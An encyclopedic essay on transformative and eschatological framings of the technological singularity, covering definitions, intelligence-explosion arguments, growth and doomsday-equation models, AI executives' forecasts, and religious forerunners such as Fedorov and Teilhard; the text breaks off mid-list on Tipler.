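# Transformative and Eschatological Framings of the Technological Singularity

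## What "singularity" and "eschatology" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Some people expect the singularity to change civilisation as much as farming or industry did, without ending it. Others expect technology to deliver what religions promised, above all freedom from death and suffering. Critics say that singularity talk is religion in technical language, and some theologians add that the salvation it offers is false.

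People in this debate draw on two vocabularies, one from mathematics, computing and science fiction, and the other from theology and the study of religion. Both sides use the terms loosely.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where matter becomes infinitely dense. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, applied it to history. In a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recounted in 1958, he said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, notes that the term now covers at least nine overlapping concepts.

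Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cut the number to three in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the institute's blog. He called the schools Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, associates them, respectively, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the British mathematician I. J. Good.

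Accelerating Change holds that people wrongly expect the future to bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Because advances in technology speed up further advances, change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and is therefore fairly predictable. Kurzweil is the best-known holder of this view, but the historian Henry Adams had a version of it in 1904. As Fisher and Severini recount, Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But an exponential curve has a finite value at every date, so a singularity in the mathematician's sense requires faster-than-exponential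 growth.

Vinge (1993) gave the second sense its classic statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, that is, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that their users could be considered superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

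He based his claim that prediction would fail on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works. Humans run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals, and the old models of the world would no longer apply. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future", where their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe. Broderick (2012), who wrote an early book on the singularity, also finds only "opacity" there.

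This horizon rules out detailed forecasts but leaves room for rough ones. When members of the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits), discussed Vinge's idea, Finney (1998) questioned the comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans, though he called it attractive. Vinge did not treat the horizon as absolute either. His essay goes on to discuss human extinction, human-level minds working as components of larger ones, and a universe "filled with benevolent gods".

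The third sense refers to a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion." Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) traces the phrase to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and finds a forerunner in a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and eventually take control. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

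Forethought's later *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the types by what AI has to improve. In a software explosion, better AI programs are enough. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion requires it to speed up chip production as well, including new factories. None of these has to be sudden. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum notes that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual climb to superhuman ability.

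Vinge's essay uses all three senses of "singularity". It uses the hardware trend to estimate the date, the intelligence explosion to explain the mechanism, and the horizon to describe the result. These senses can conflict, because if change followed a curve smooth enough to forecast, the point beyond which we can't predict the future would be much further away.

### Eden's formula

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, defines the singularity by three elements that careful accounts share: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which Eden compares to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outsider can see nothing and from which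 nothing returns. Superintelligence is an intellect that exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, by so much that an IQ score would be meaningless.

Discontinuity is the loosest of the three. Eden allows it to last from a few hours to several decades, and he uses the term for both the size of the change and the impossibility of seeing past it. It is also the term that dissenters attack. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the step need be no more important than earlier leaps in complexity. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the industrial revolution already met the usual criteria, among them unpredictable technological growth and a disorienting transformation of human life. By his dating, that singularity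 "was over by the close of 1918". If he is right, those criteria do not imply an end of history.

Eden warns that "singularity" covers two scenarios that differ in almost every way. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Writers call this second route intelligence amplification, or IA. Vinge distinguished the two in 1993 and thought IA was very likely the easier route. People who "believe in the singularity" may therefore dread it or hope to live long enough to take part, depending on which scenario they mean.

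### The religious terms

Eschatology is teaching about the end of history and the final fate of humanity. The word comes from the Greek *eschatos*, "last", and entered English around 1844. Judaism, Christianity and Islam describe history as linear, with resurrection and judgement near its end. Indian religions more often describe it as cyclical. In Hinduism, Kalki, the last incarnation of the god Vishnu, ends a corrupt age, and then the cycle begins again. So an eschatology need not describe a permanent end, though the Christian ones that critics of AI mostly have in mind do.

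Apocalypticism is the belief that the present order is about to fall and give way to another. A Christian who expects the Last Judgement has an eschatology, and is also apocalyptic if they expect it within a few years rather than at some unknown date.

To hold a messianic belief is to expect deliverance through a saviour. The Jewish Messiah and the Islamic Mahdi are individual people, but when the term is used more broadly, the saviour may also be a group or a machine.

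Millennialism is the belief in a coming age of peace and plenty on earth. The name comes from the thousand years in Revelation 20 when Satan is bound and the resurrected faithful reign with Christ. Catastrophic millennialists think the existing order is corrupt beyond repair and must collapse before the good age can start. Gradual millennialists (scholars usually say "progressive") think the good age arrives step by step, with the help of human effort. Protestant theology has a roughly parallel split between premillennialists, who expect Christ to return before the thousand years, and postmillennialists, who expect him to return after them.

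A forecast of steady technological improvement towards abundance can therefore be millennial even if it includes no disaster. A golden age is also distinct from the end of history. Even in Revelation, Satan's release, a last battle and the judgement all come after the thousand years.

### "Rapture of the nerds"

Critics often call the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", a phrase that joins the two vocabularies. Many American evangelicals believe that at the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke is that programmers expect the same thing, with computers in place of heaven.

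People usually credit the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, but he seems not to have claimed to have invented it. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), a review of MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), quotes the phrase as "the Rapture for nerds". In September 2012 the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, who had just published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*, answered readers' questions in an online conversation, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky, Newcomb and others, 2012). One participant traced the phrase "approximately" to a character in *The Cassini Division* who mocks a faction of posthumans. Stross then reported that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere. This evidence is second-hand, and Stross could not remember the original source, so the inventor remains unknown.

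Believers as well as hostile outsiders made much the same joke at the time. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, a review essay in the magazine *Red Herring*, reported that Extropians jokingly called the strangeness they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". Doctorow and Stross, who wrote the novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, were milder than the polemical use of its title suggests. In the 2012 conversation, Doctorow spoke of "measured ambivalence", and Stross called himself a sceptic and "not a hater".

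### Five features of an eschatological expectation

A nickname settles nothing about whether a given statement is eschatological, and a list of features does the job better. The checklist below is this reference's own working tool. No scholar of religion has endorsed it, and it follows the Abrahamic pattern more closely than the Indian one. An expectation is eschatological to the degree that the event is:

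1. Final: nothing that happens later undoes it or matters on the same scale.
2. Total: it changes every part of life, for everyone.
3. Imminent: people now alive should expect to see it.
4. Inevitable: no choice by individuals or governments can prevent it.
5. A bringer of salvation or judgement: it frees people from death, suffering or want for good, or it passes a verdict that divides or condemns them.

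Eden stresses that serious accounts of AI risk attribute the danger to the machine's indifference to people, not to malevolence. A machine that destroyed humanity while pursuing some other goal would not have judged anyone. A forecast of such an extinction counts as final and total but lacks the fifth feature, unless the speaker presents the disaster as deserved or expects a chosen group to survive it.

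Texts seldom fit all five criteria neatly. Vinge's singularity meets three fairly clearly, one partially and one not at all. It is total and imminent. It is final for the human era, though a posthuman history follows. He calls it inevitable, but with a condition. He does not promise salvation, since humans might go extinct or live alongside benevolent gods.

### What people expect and how they hold it

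The checklist covers only what someone expects, not how they hold that belief. How they hold it depends on how confident they are, whether they can name evidence that would change their mind, and whether they do change it when that evidence arrives. Someone can treat a claim about the end of the world as a forecast open to revision, or hold a modest claim about next year's software as dogma.

Fisher and Severini draw a similar distinction. They divide "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, into a strong camp that thinks the change inevitable and a weak camp that thinks it probable. Vinge is their first example of the strong camp. Their example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought the arrival of posthumanity depended on whether current technological trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible. He considered both likely but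 not certain.

The division is useful, but it combines inevitability with certainty, and a writer can claim that nobody can stop the singularity without being certain that it will happen. Vinge's 1993 essay does this. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and also described what the world would look like if it could not. If single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". Readers could test this more easily than his first published statement, from 1983. Fisher and Severini report that in the earlier statement he was surer of the event than of the processes that would cause it, which he called "not important".

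Two invented statements about 2040 show how the scoring works.

Statement A: "By 2040 AI systems will do most office work in rich countries, and parliaments will still be arguing about how to tax the owners."

Statement B: "By 2040 a superintelligence will exist whatever anyone does, and it will end death and want for everyone, for ever."

| Feature | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Final | No: the arguments go on | Yes: "for ever" |
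| Total | No: one kind of work, in some countries | Yes: everyone, and death itself |
| Imminent | Yes: 2040 | Yes: 2040 |
| Inevitable | No: a prediction, with no claim that nobody could prevent it | Yes: "whatever anyone does" |
| Salvation or judgement | No | Yes: salvation |
| Score | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

An expectation can have all five features and still be treated as a forecast. Suppose an engineer gives B, which has all five, a probability of 60 per cent. She writes down which results over the next five years would halve that figure, and halves it when they come in. A consultant, meanwhile, is certain of A, which has only one of the features. Each year the employment figures don't match his prediction, and he moves the date back but stays just as certain, because no figures would change his mind.

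## The case for a transition that civilisation survives

In the transition view, a singularity would be a very large historical change after which civilisation and its problems go on. Those who hold this view can accept most of what singularity writers predict, including machines far more capable than any person. But they expect people to go on arguing about money, law and power afterwards, as people did after the arrival of farming and steam power.

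The case that civilisation would survive the transition rests on an argument about how machines might improve themselves and on the record of past economic growth. Its proponents have also described life after the transition, but they agree much less about that.

### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion starts from an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that surpasses people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It would design better machines, which would design better ones in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

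Good's argument ends with very capable machines in existence, and his condition that they be docile assumes that people will still be around to control them. His phrase "last invention" sounds like the end times, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but neither remark is a step in the argument.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's sketch into numbered premises. He uses three terms. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

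1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. Therefore, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems.

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a physical system, so engineers should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. He adds that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence without planning. The premise requires only that the machine behave intelligently, so a reader who doubts that a computer could be conscious can still accept it.

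Premise 2 depends on how engineers reach human-level intelligence. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as a learning program that gets better with more computing power, a later version will pass the human level. Some methods can't be extended. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to adapt it to create something smarter. Copying a brain exactly might have the same limitation.

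The intelligence explosion depends on premise 3, which requires that the gains in intelligence not shrink too quickly from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty generations multiply the starting level by about 117. If instead each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines improve for ever but never reach 22 per cent above their starting level. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how hard it is to design minds, which logic alone can't establish.

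The percentages also depend on intelligence being measurable on a scale. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published version does define each term, by comparison with people and mice. But these comparisons provide no unit of intelligence, so nobody can check whether a machine has become 10 per cent more intelligent or only 5 per cent.

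Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years. The philosopher Prinz (2013) takes this to mean that AI++ may be likely but will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive, unless people find ways to live much longer. He gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples of defeaters. Vernor Vinge had already given a reason to doubt that motivation would run out. Fisher and Severini point out that in 1993 he listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces driving the singularity, because whoever built superintelligent machines first would gain so much. They propose adding this "competition explosion" to the two mechanisms Chalmers names, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion.

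Chalmers's conclusion has none of the five features of an eschatological expectation. He concludes that a certain kind of machine will exist within centuries, unless defeaters prevent it. That event is not final, total, imminent or inevitable, and he predicts no salvation or judgement. In the last part of *The singularity*, he presupposes that the world will continue afterwards and asks what place humans would have in it, whether a person could move into a computer and remain the same person, and which limits on the design of AI would make a good outcome more likely.

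His premises don't guarantee survival either, since mice share the planet with people only on terms that people set. A writer has to add further claims to conclude either that AI++ ends history or that civilisation carries on. The argument for an ending might add, for example, that the first such machine takes control of everything and that nothing later can dislodge it. Even the stronger thesis that the philosopher Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis describes a break in history, not its end. After the break, the fate of humanity would depend mostly on people's dealings with artificial agents, so what people do would still matter.

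### Farming, industry and a possible third revolution

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson looked for precedents for such a transition. He found that a few periods of steady growth, which he called modes, fit estimates of world output over two million years well. Output doubles at a fixed interval within each mode, and that interval becomes much shorter when a new mode begins.

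| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If a new growth mode arrived with a speed-up similar to earlier ones, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century. He also noticed that each mode enlarged the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next one took over. That is roughly eight doublings, which would take about four months at sixteen days each, and another mode could then follow, since nothing in the pattern implies that any mode is the last.

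Two transitions are a thin basis for predicting a third. The world economy has also never grown at the industrial rate in Hanson's table, which is the rate his model approaches as industry displaces farming. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows the latest doubling of world output taking from 2000 to 2019. The early data are also rough. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones, whose historical population figures many researchers use, as conceding that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

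In a 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on the effect on society, a machine could meet it while lacking many human abilities. A machine as clever as a person could fall short if it cost too much to run.

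Open Philanthropy reported in 2021 that a draft forecast by Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the rate at the time. She put the probability of such AI by 2100 at about 80 per cent. With growth that fast, the economy would double in about three or four years. That is very fast by any historical standard but far slower than Hanson's doubling time of nine to sixteen days, so two people who both expect "transformative AI" may expect quite different rates of growth.

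The comparison with farming also shows that a "transformative" change can leave many of the people who live through it worse off. According to Roodman, for most of history better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep mostly served to feed more people, while the material standard of living hardly improved and may have fallen.

Surviving the last two transitions does not show that the next one is survivable. Karnofsky's phrase "or more significant" sets no upper limit, so AI that killed everyone would qualify as transformative. The two precedents are also a biased sample, because nobody would be here to count them if humanity had not survived them. They do show that an enormous change in how people live need not be an end, so anyone who says that AI will bring an end has to explain what makes this case different.

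### The doomsday equation

Fitting a single curve to the growth record, instead of separate modes, gives a much stranger result. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The growth equation gives an infinite value at that date, so the equation must fail by then.

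Population models usually start with a growth rate, the yearly increase as a share of the population. If the rate stays constant, the population grows exponentially and doubles at fixed intervals. For most species, biologists let the rate fall as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. Growth then levels off, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues reversed this for humans, arguing that people communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. In their model, a larger population copes with nature better, so the growth rate rises with the population.

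If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, the yearly increase is proportional to N squared:

dN/dt = cN²

Under this equation, 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Exponential growth never makes N infinite, because 1/N then shrinks by a constant proportion each year and gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

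The model in *Doomsday* is slightly more general, with an exponent that the data can set. Fitting it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, von Foerster and colleagues obtained:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent was so close to 1 that the straight-line picture is almost exact. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and found a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, long before any date astronomers gave for the start of the universe.

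On this curve, the population doubles in about half the time left. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the first doubling would take about 34 years, the next 17, and the one after that 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years. Chalmers's explosion of speed has the same form. If one generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to less than four years, however many generations there are.

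The formula does well for a while and then goes badly wrong. The real figures below are rounded UN estimates.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 (start of year) | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

By September 2026 the formula gives more than a trillion people.

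The exact day was partly a joke. The decimal .87 does correspond to 13 November, but that was also von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was plus or minus five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen made both points to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, a *Newsweek* article published that day. Population figures already contradict the forecast, even allowing for the margin of error. If doomsday is moved to the late edge of the margin, in 2032, the same formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number.

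Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite either. *Time* reported in 1960 that he did not really believe humanity would breed until it filled the universe. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and always kept a straight face in public. His papers show that he and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death before they settled on "squeezed".

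### Why the curve failed

For about thirty years, world population kept pace with the equation or ran ahead of it. Umpleby's list of articles on the forecast includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Demographers and mathematicians had attacked the original paper in letters to *Science*, with phrases such as "manifestly absurd". Yet textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography went on citing the equation, usually at face value, according to MacEachern's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, October 2026). MacEachern estimates that population began to fall behind the equation around 1993.

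Anyone watching the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the model failing much earlier, by the late 1970s. Under the formula, the rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Roodman puts the real peak at 2.1 per cent, in 1968, and says the rate has since halved. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026), citing ABC News, puts the peak at 2.3 per cent, in 1963. Growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, which put the total far enough ahead to hide the slowdown for a quarter of a century.

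Growth slowed because families had fewer children. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), a comment published on the predicted day, links their choice to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The criticism is fair of the equation but a little harsh as a judgement of the whole paper, because *Doomsday* ends by calling for a birth rate of about half the existing one, or just over two children per family. It assumes that society would have to build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and mentions legislation and heavy taxes as suggestions. Some governments did use force, and Pielke cites the enormous harm done by India's sterilisations in the 1970s and China's one-child policy. But birth rates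 also fell in countries without such programmes.

A trend that had lasted two thousand years, with a plausible mechanism behind it, broke within a decade of the paper's publication. Pielke notes that the forecast was conditional. The paper had shown that the trend could not continue for another century, and it did not. It is sensible to read any finite-time singularity the same way, as a sign that something must change before the predicted date. The equation can't identify what will change or what will happen on the date itself.

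Later modellers have also interpreted their singularities as transitions. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* estimates a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years, from both population and economic output, and interprets it as a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour". In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) refitted the population curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds the doomsday pattern only from about 1700 onwards, with population reaching infinity in 2030. Another version of the same work, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), replaces the infinity with a maximum, so that population peaks in 2030 and then declines. The UN, by Pielke's account, expects the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion. In both forecasts, humanity survives the peak and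 population declines.

### Roodman's model

Output might still follow the curve even if population no longer does. David Roodman studied this question for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought output reflected a society's capacity to innovate better than population did. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is four million people living on $400 each, and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

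A single smooth curve can't represent the Black Death or a world war, so Roodman built random shocks into the equation. He hoped that the shocks would also make infinite output possible rather than certain, but it remained almost certain. He ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019, with chance disturbances and slightly different settings on each run. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it would never do so was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

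That last figure holds only if the model is right, so it isn't a real probability. Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and checking how the next observation compared with the simulations. Output in 1820 was in the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The industrial revolution therefore looks like a break with the past, as Hanson's modes imply, and the recent slowdown may be another.

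Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, let natural resources change along with the economy, so that they could run out. Output in the model then stays finite, but explosive growth can lead to an implosion. He concludes only that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run, and that the steady growth of the last century or so in industrial countries is a poor guide to the range of possible futures.

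The argument that AI could bring the acceleration back rests on the feedback loop that once drove it. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This loop ended with the demographic transition, when people grew richer and had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra minds. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, explains that in the most plausible growth models new ideas become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Faster-than-exponential growth also requires output to increase the population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that this account explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the constant growth of income per person in the richest economies over the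 last 150. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and asks how likely it is by 2100.

AI could close the loop again, because a company can spend its profits on more computers and run more AI workers on them, without waiting twenty years for each one to grow up. This is the best part of the growth argument, because it explains why the reason the 1960 equation failed might no longer apply. But if AI can't do most of what researchers do, or if factories, energy and regulation hold everything else back, output will not turn into enough new ideas. Computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology" expect such obstacles to keep the pace slow. Growth in output may also be stopped by something that nobody's equation includes, as population growth was after 1960.

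### The far side, as its forecasters describe it

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, is the fullest description of such a transition by anyone who runs an AI company. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working faster than people do. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. He expects it to make fifty to a hundred years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

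He reaches that figure by asking what intelligence can't speed up. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, so experiments take time. Some fields lack data that intelligence can't replace, such as measurements that require a larger particle accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far greater intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, clinical trials and public habits also slow progress, and constraints of this kind held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Physical laws can't be changed. Amodei expects intelligent systems to find ways round many of these limits over time. He therefore rejects both the view that the world will be transformed within days and the view that extra intelligence will make little difference.

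In the same essay, Amodei refuses the role of prophet. One reason he gives for having written little about the benefits of AI until then is that many people in the field talk as if it were their mission to lead humanity to salvation. He calls it dangerous to see practical technological goals in "essentially religious terms". But the historian Nils Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, counts Amodei among the heads of AI companies who cast themselves "at least as prophets".

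The essay supports both men to some extent. Amodei follows the transition view in naming bottlenecks and giving ranges of years. But the results he lists include the prevention of nearly all infectious disease, the end of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan, which is a good part of what religions have promised. Gilman also quotes his later estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei therefore thinks civilisation will probably survive, but readers who take the transition view as reassurance have misread him.

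*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, is lighter in tone. It opens by claiming that humanity is already past the event horizon and that the takeoff has begun. In the 2030s, Altman writes, people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. They will get used to each wonder and soon demand the next. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects people to find new things to do, and notes that today's office work satisfies those who do it even though a farmer of a thousand years ago would find it absurd. He explains the calm by saying that exponential progress looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back, though the curve is the same throughout. Altman's use of "event horizon" departs from that of Vinge, who meant a point beyond which the future could not be foreseen, because Altman describes what life will be like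 after it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask the reader to imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. The three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would then have lasted less than four months. Institutions would have had to adapt to nuclear weapons ten times as fast, while other similarly important inventions kept arriving.

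MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will speed up while human deliberation does not. They list "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, a scramble for resources in space, and the question of what people owe to digital minds. They do not think everyone can wait for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve these problems, because some decisions will have to be made before it arrives. Some may also be hard to reverse. A regime that used AI to make itself permanent would be an example of lock-in, a state of the world that becomes practically impossible to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect history to go on, but they think a few of its outcomes could be final, and in that respect they are closer to eschatology than Altman is.

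Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, told Gilman in September 2026 that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. Language was one, he said, and nobody at the time could have announced that it was about to reorganise human society. He thinks the AI singularity will always seem to be about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before lift-off.

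Kelly is right about exponential curves. Any stretch of one looks like any other after a change of scale, so no point on it is special. But the doubling time of the 1960 curve shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, so observers could tell roughly where they stood on it. They could also tell that they had left it when the growth rate fell. History also only partly supports Kelly, since people may miss the start of a great change and still recognise it long before it is over. The first speakers left no comment, but Friedrich Engels was already writing about an "industrial revolution" in England in 1845, while it was still going on.

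Kelly calls himself a "protopian". He expects things to get better unevenly and in small steps, each bringing new problems. He finds it "kind of silly" that people offer only two futures for AI, immortality or extinction. He is religious, but doesn't believe in perfect worlds on earth. He told Gilman that paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

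## The case for technology as salvation

Kelly would turn down paradise, but other people want it and think engineers could build it. They admit that their hope is as large as a religious one, but they see no reason to give it up for that, because they believe nothing in physics rules it out.

### Resurrection as a common task

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. His followers published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. He argued that each generation lives on what its parents made and then takes their place, so the living owe the dead a debt they can repay in full only by bringing them back to life. He blamed death on blind natural forces, which he thought people could learn to control. He wanted armies to stop fighting one another and work on controlling the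 weather instead, so that harvests no longer failed. Scientists would learn to find and reassemble the particles of their ancestors' bodies. Each generation would resurrect the one before it, and the resurrected would settle other planets because the earth could not hold them all.

Fedorov read the Last Judgement as a warning of what would happen unless people carried out the common task of resurrecting the dead. He therefore hoped for as much as Christian eschatology promises, but did not think it inevitable. The weak point in his plan is that it depends on gathering the particles of the dead. The atoms of a long-dead body have since passed through soil, plants and other people, and even recovering all of them would not reveal how they were once arranged.

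Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, expected evolution to lead to union with God. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he argued that matter tends to become more complex, and that consciousness grows with complexity. Living things had covered the planet with a biosphere, and human thought was now adding a "noosphere", a layer of minds in ever closer contact. He extrapolated this trend to an "Omega Point" where all minds converge, which he identified with Christ. The Church would not let him publish the book, and it came out only after his death. In a 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of it as nonsense. Most biologists would object that evolution has no destination. Some lineages have become more complex, but bacteria have flourished for over three billion years without doing so.

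The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point" for a theory that he presented as ordinary physics. His argument in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe will stop expanding and collapse.
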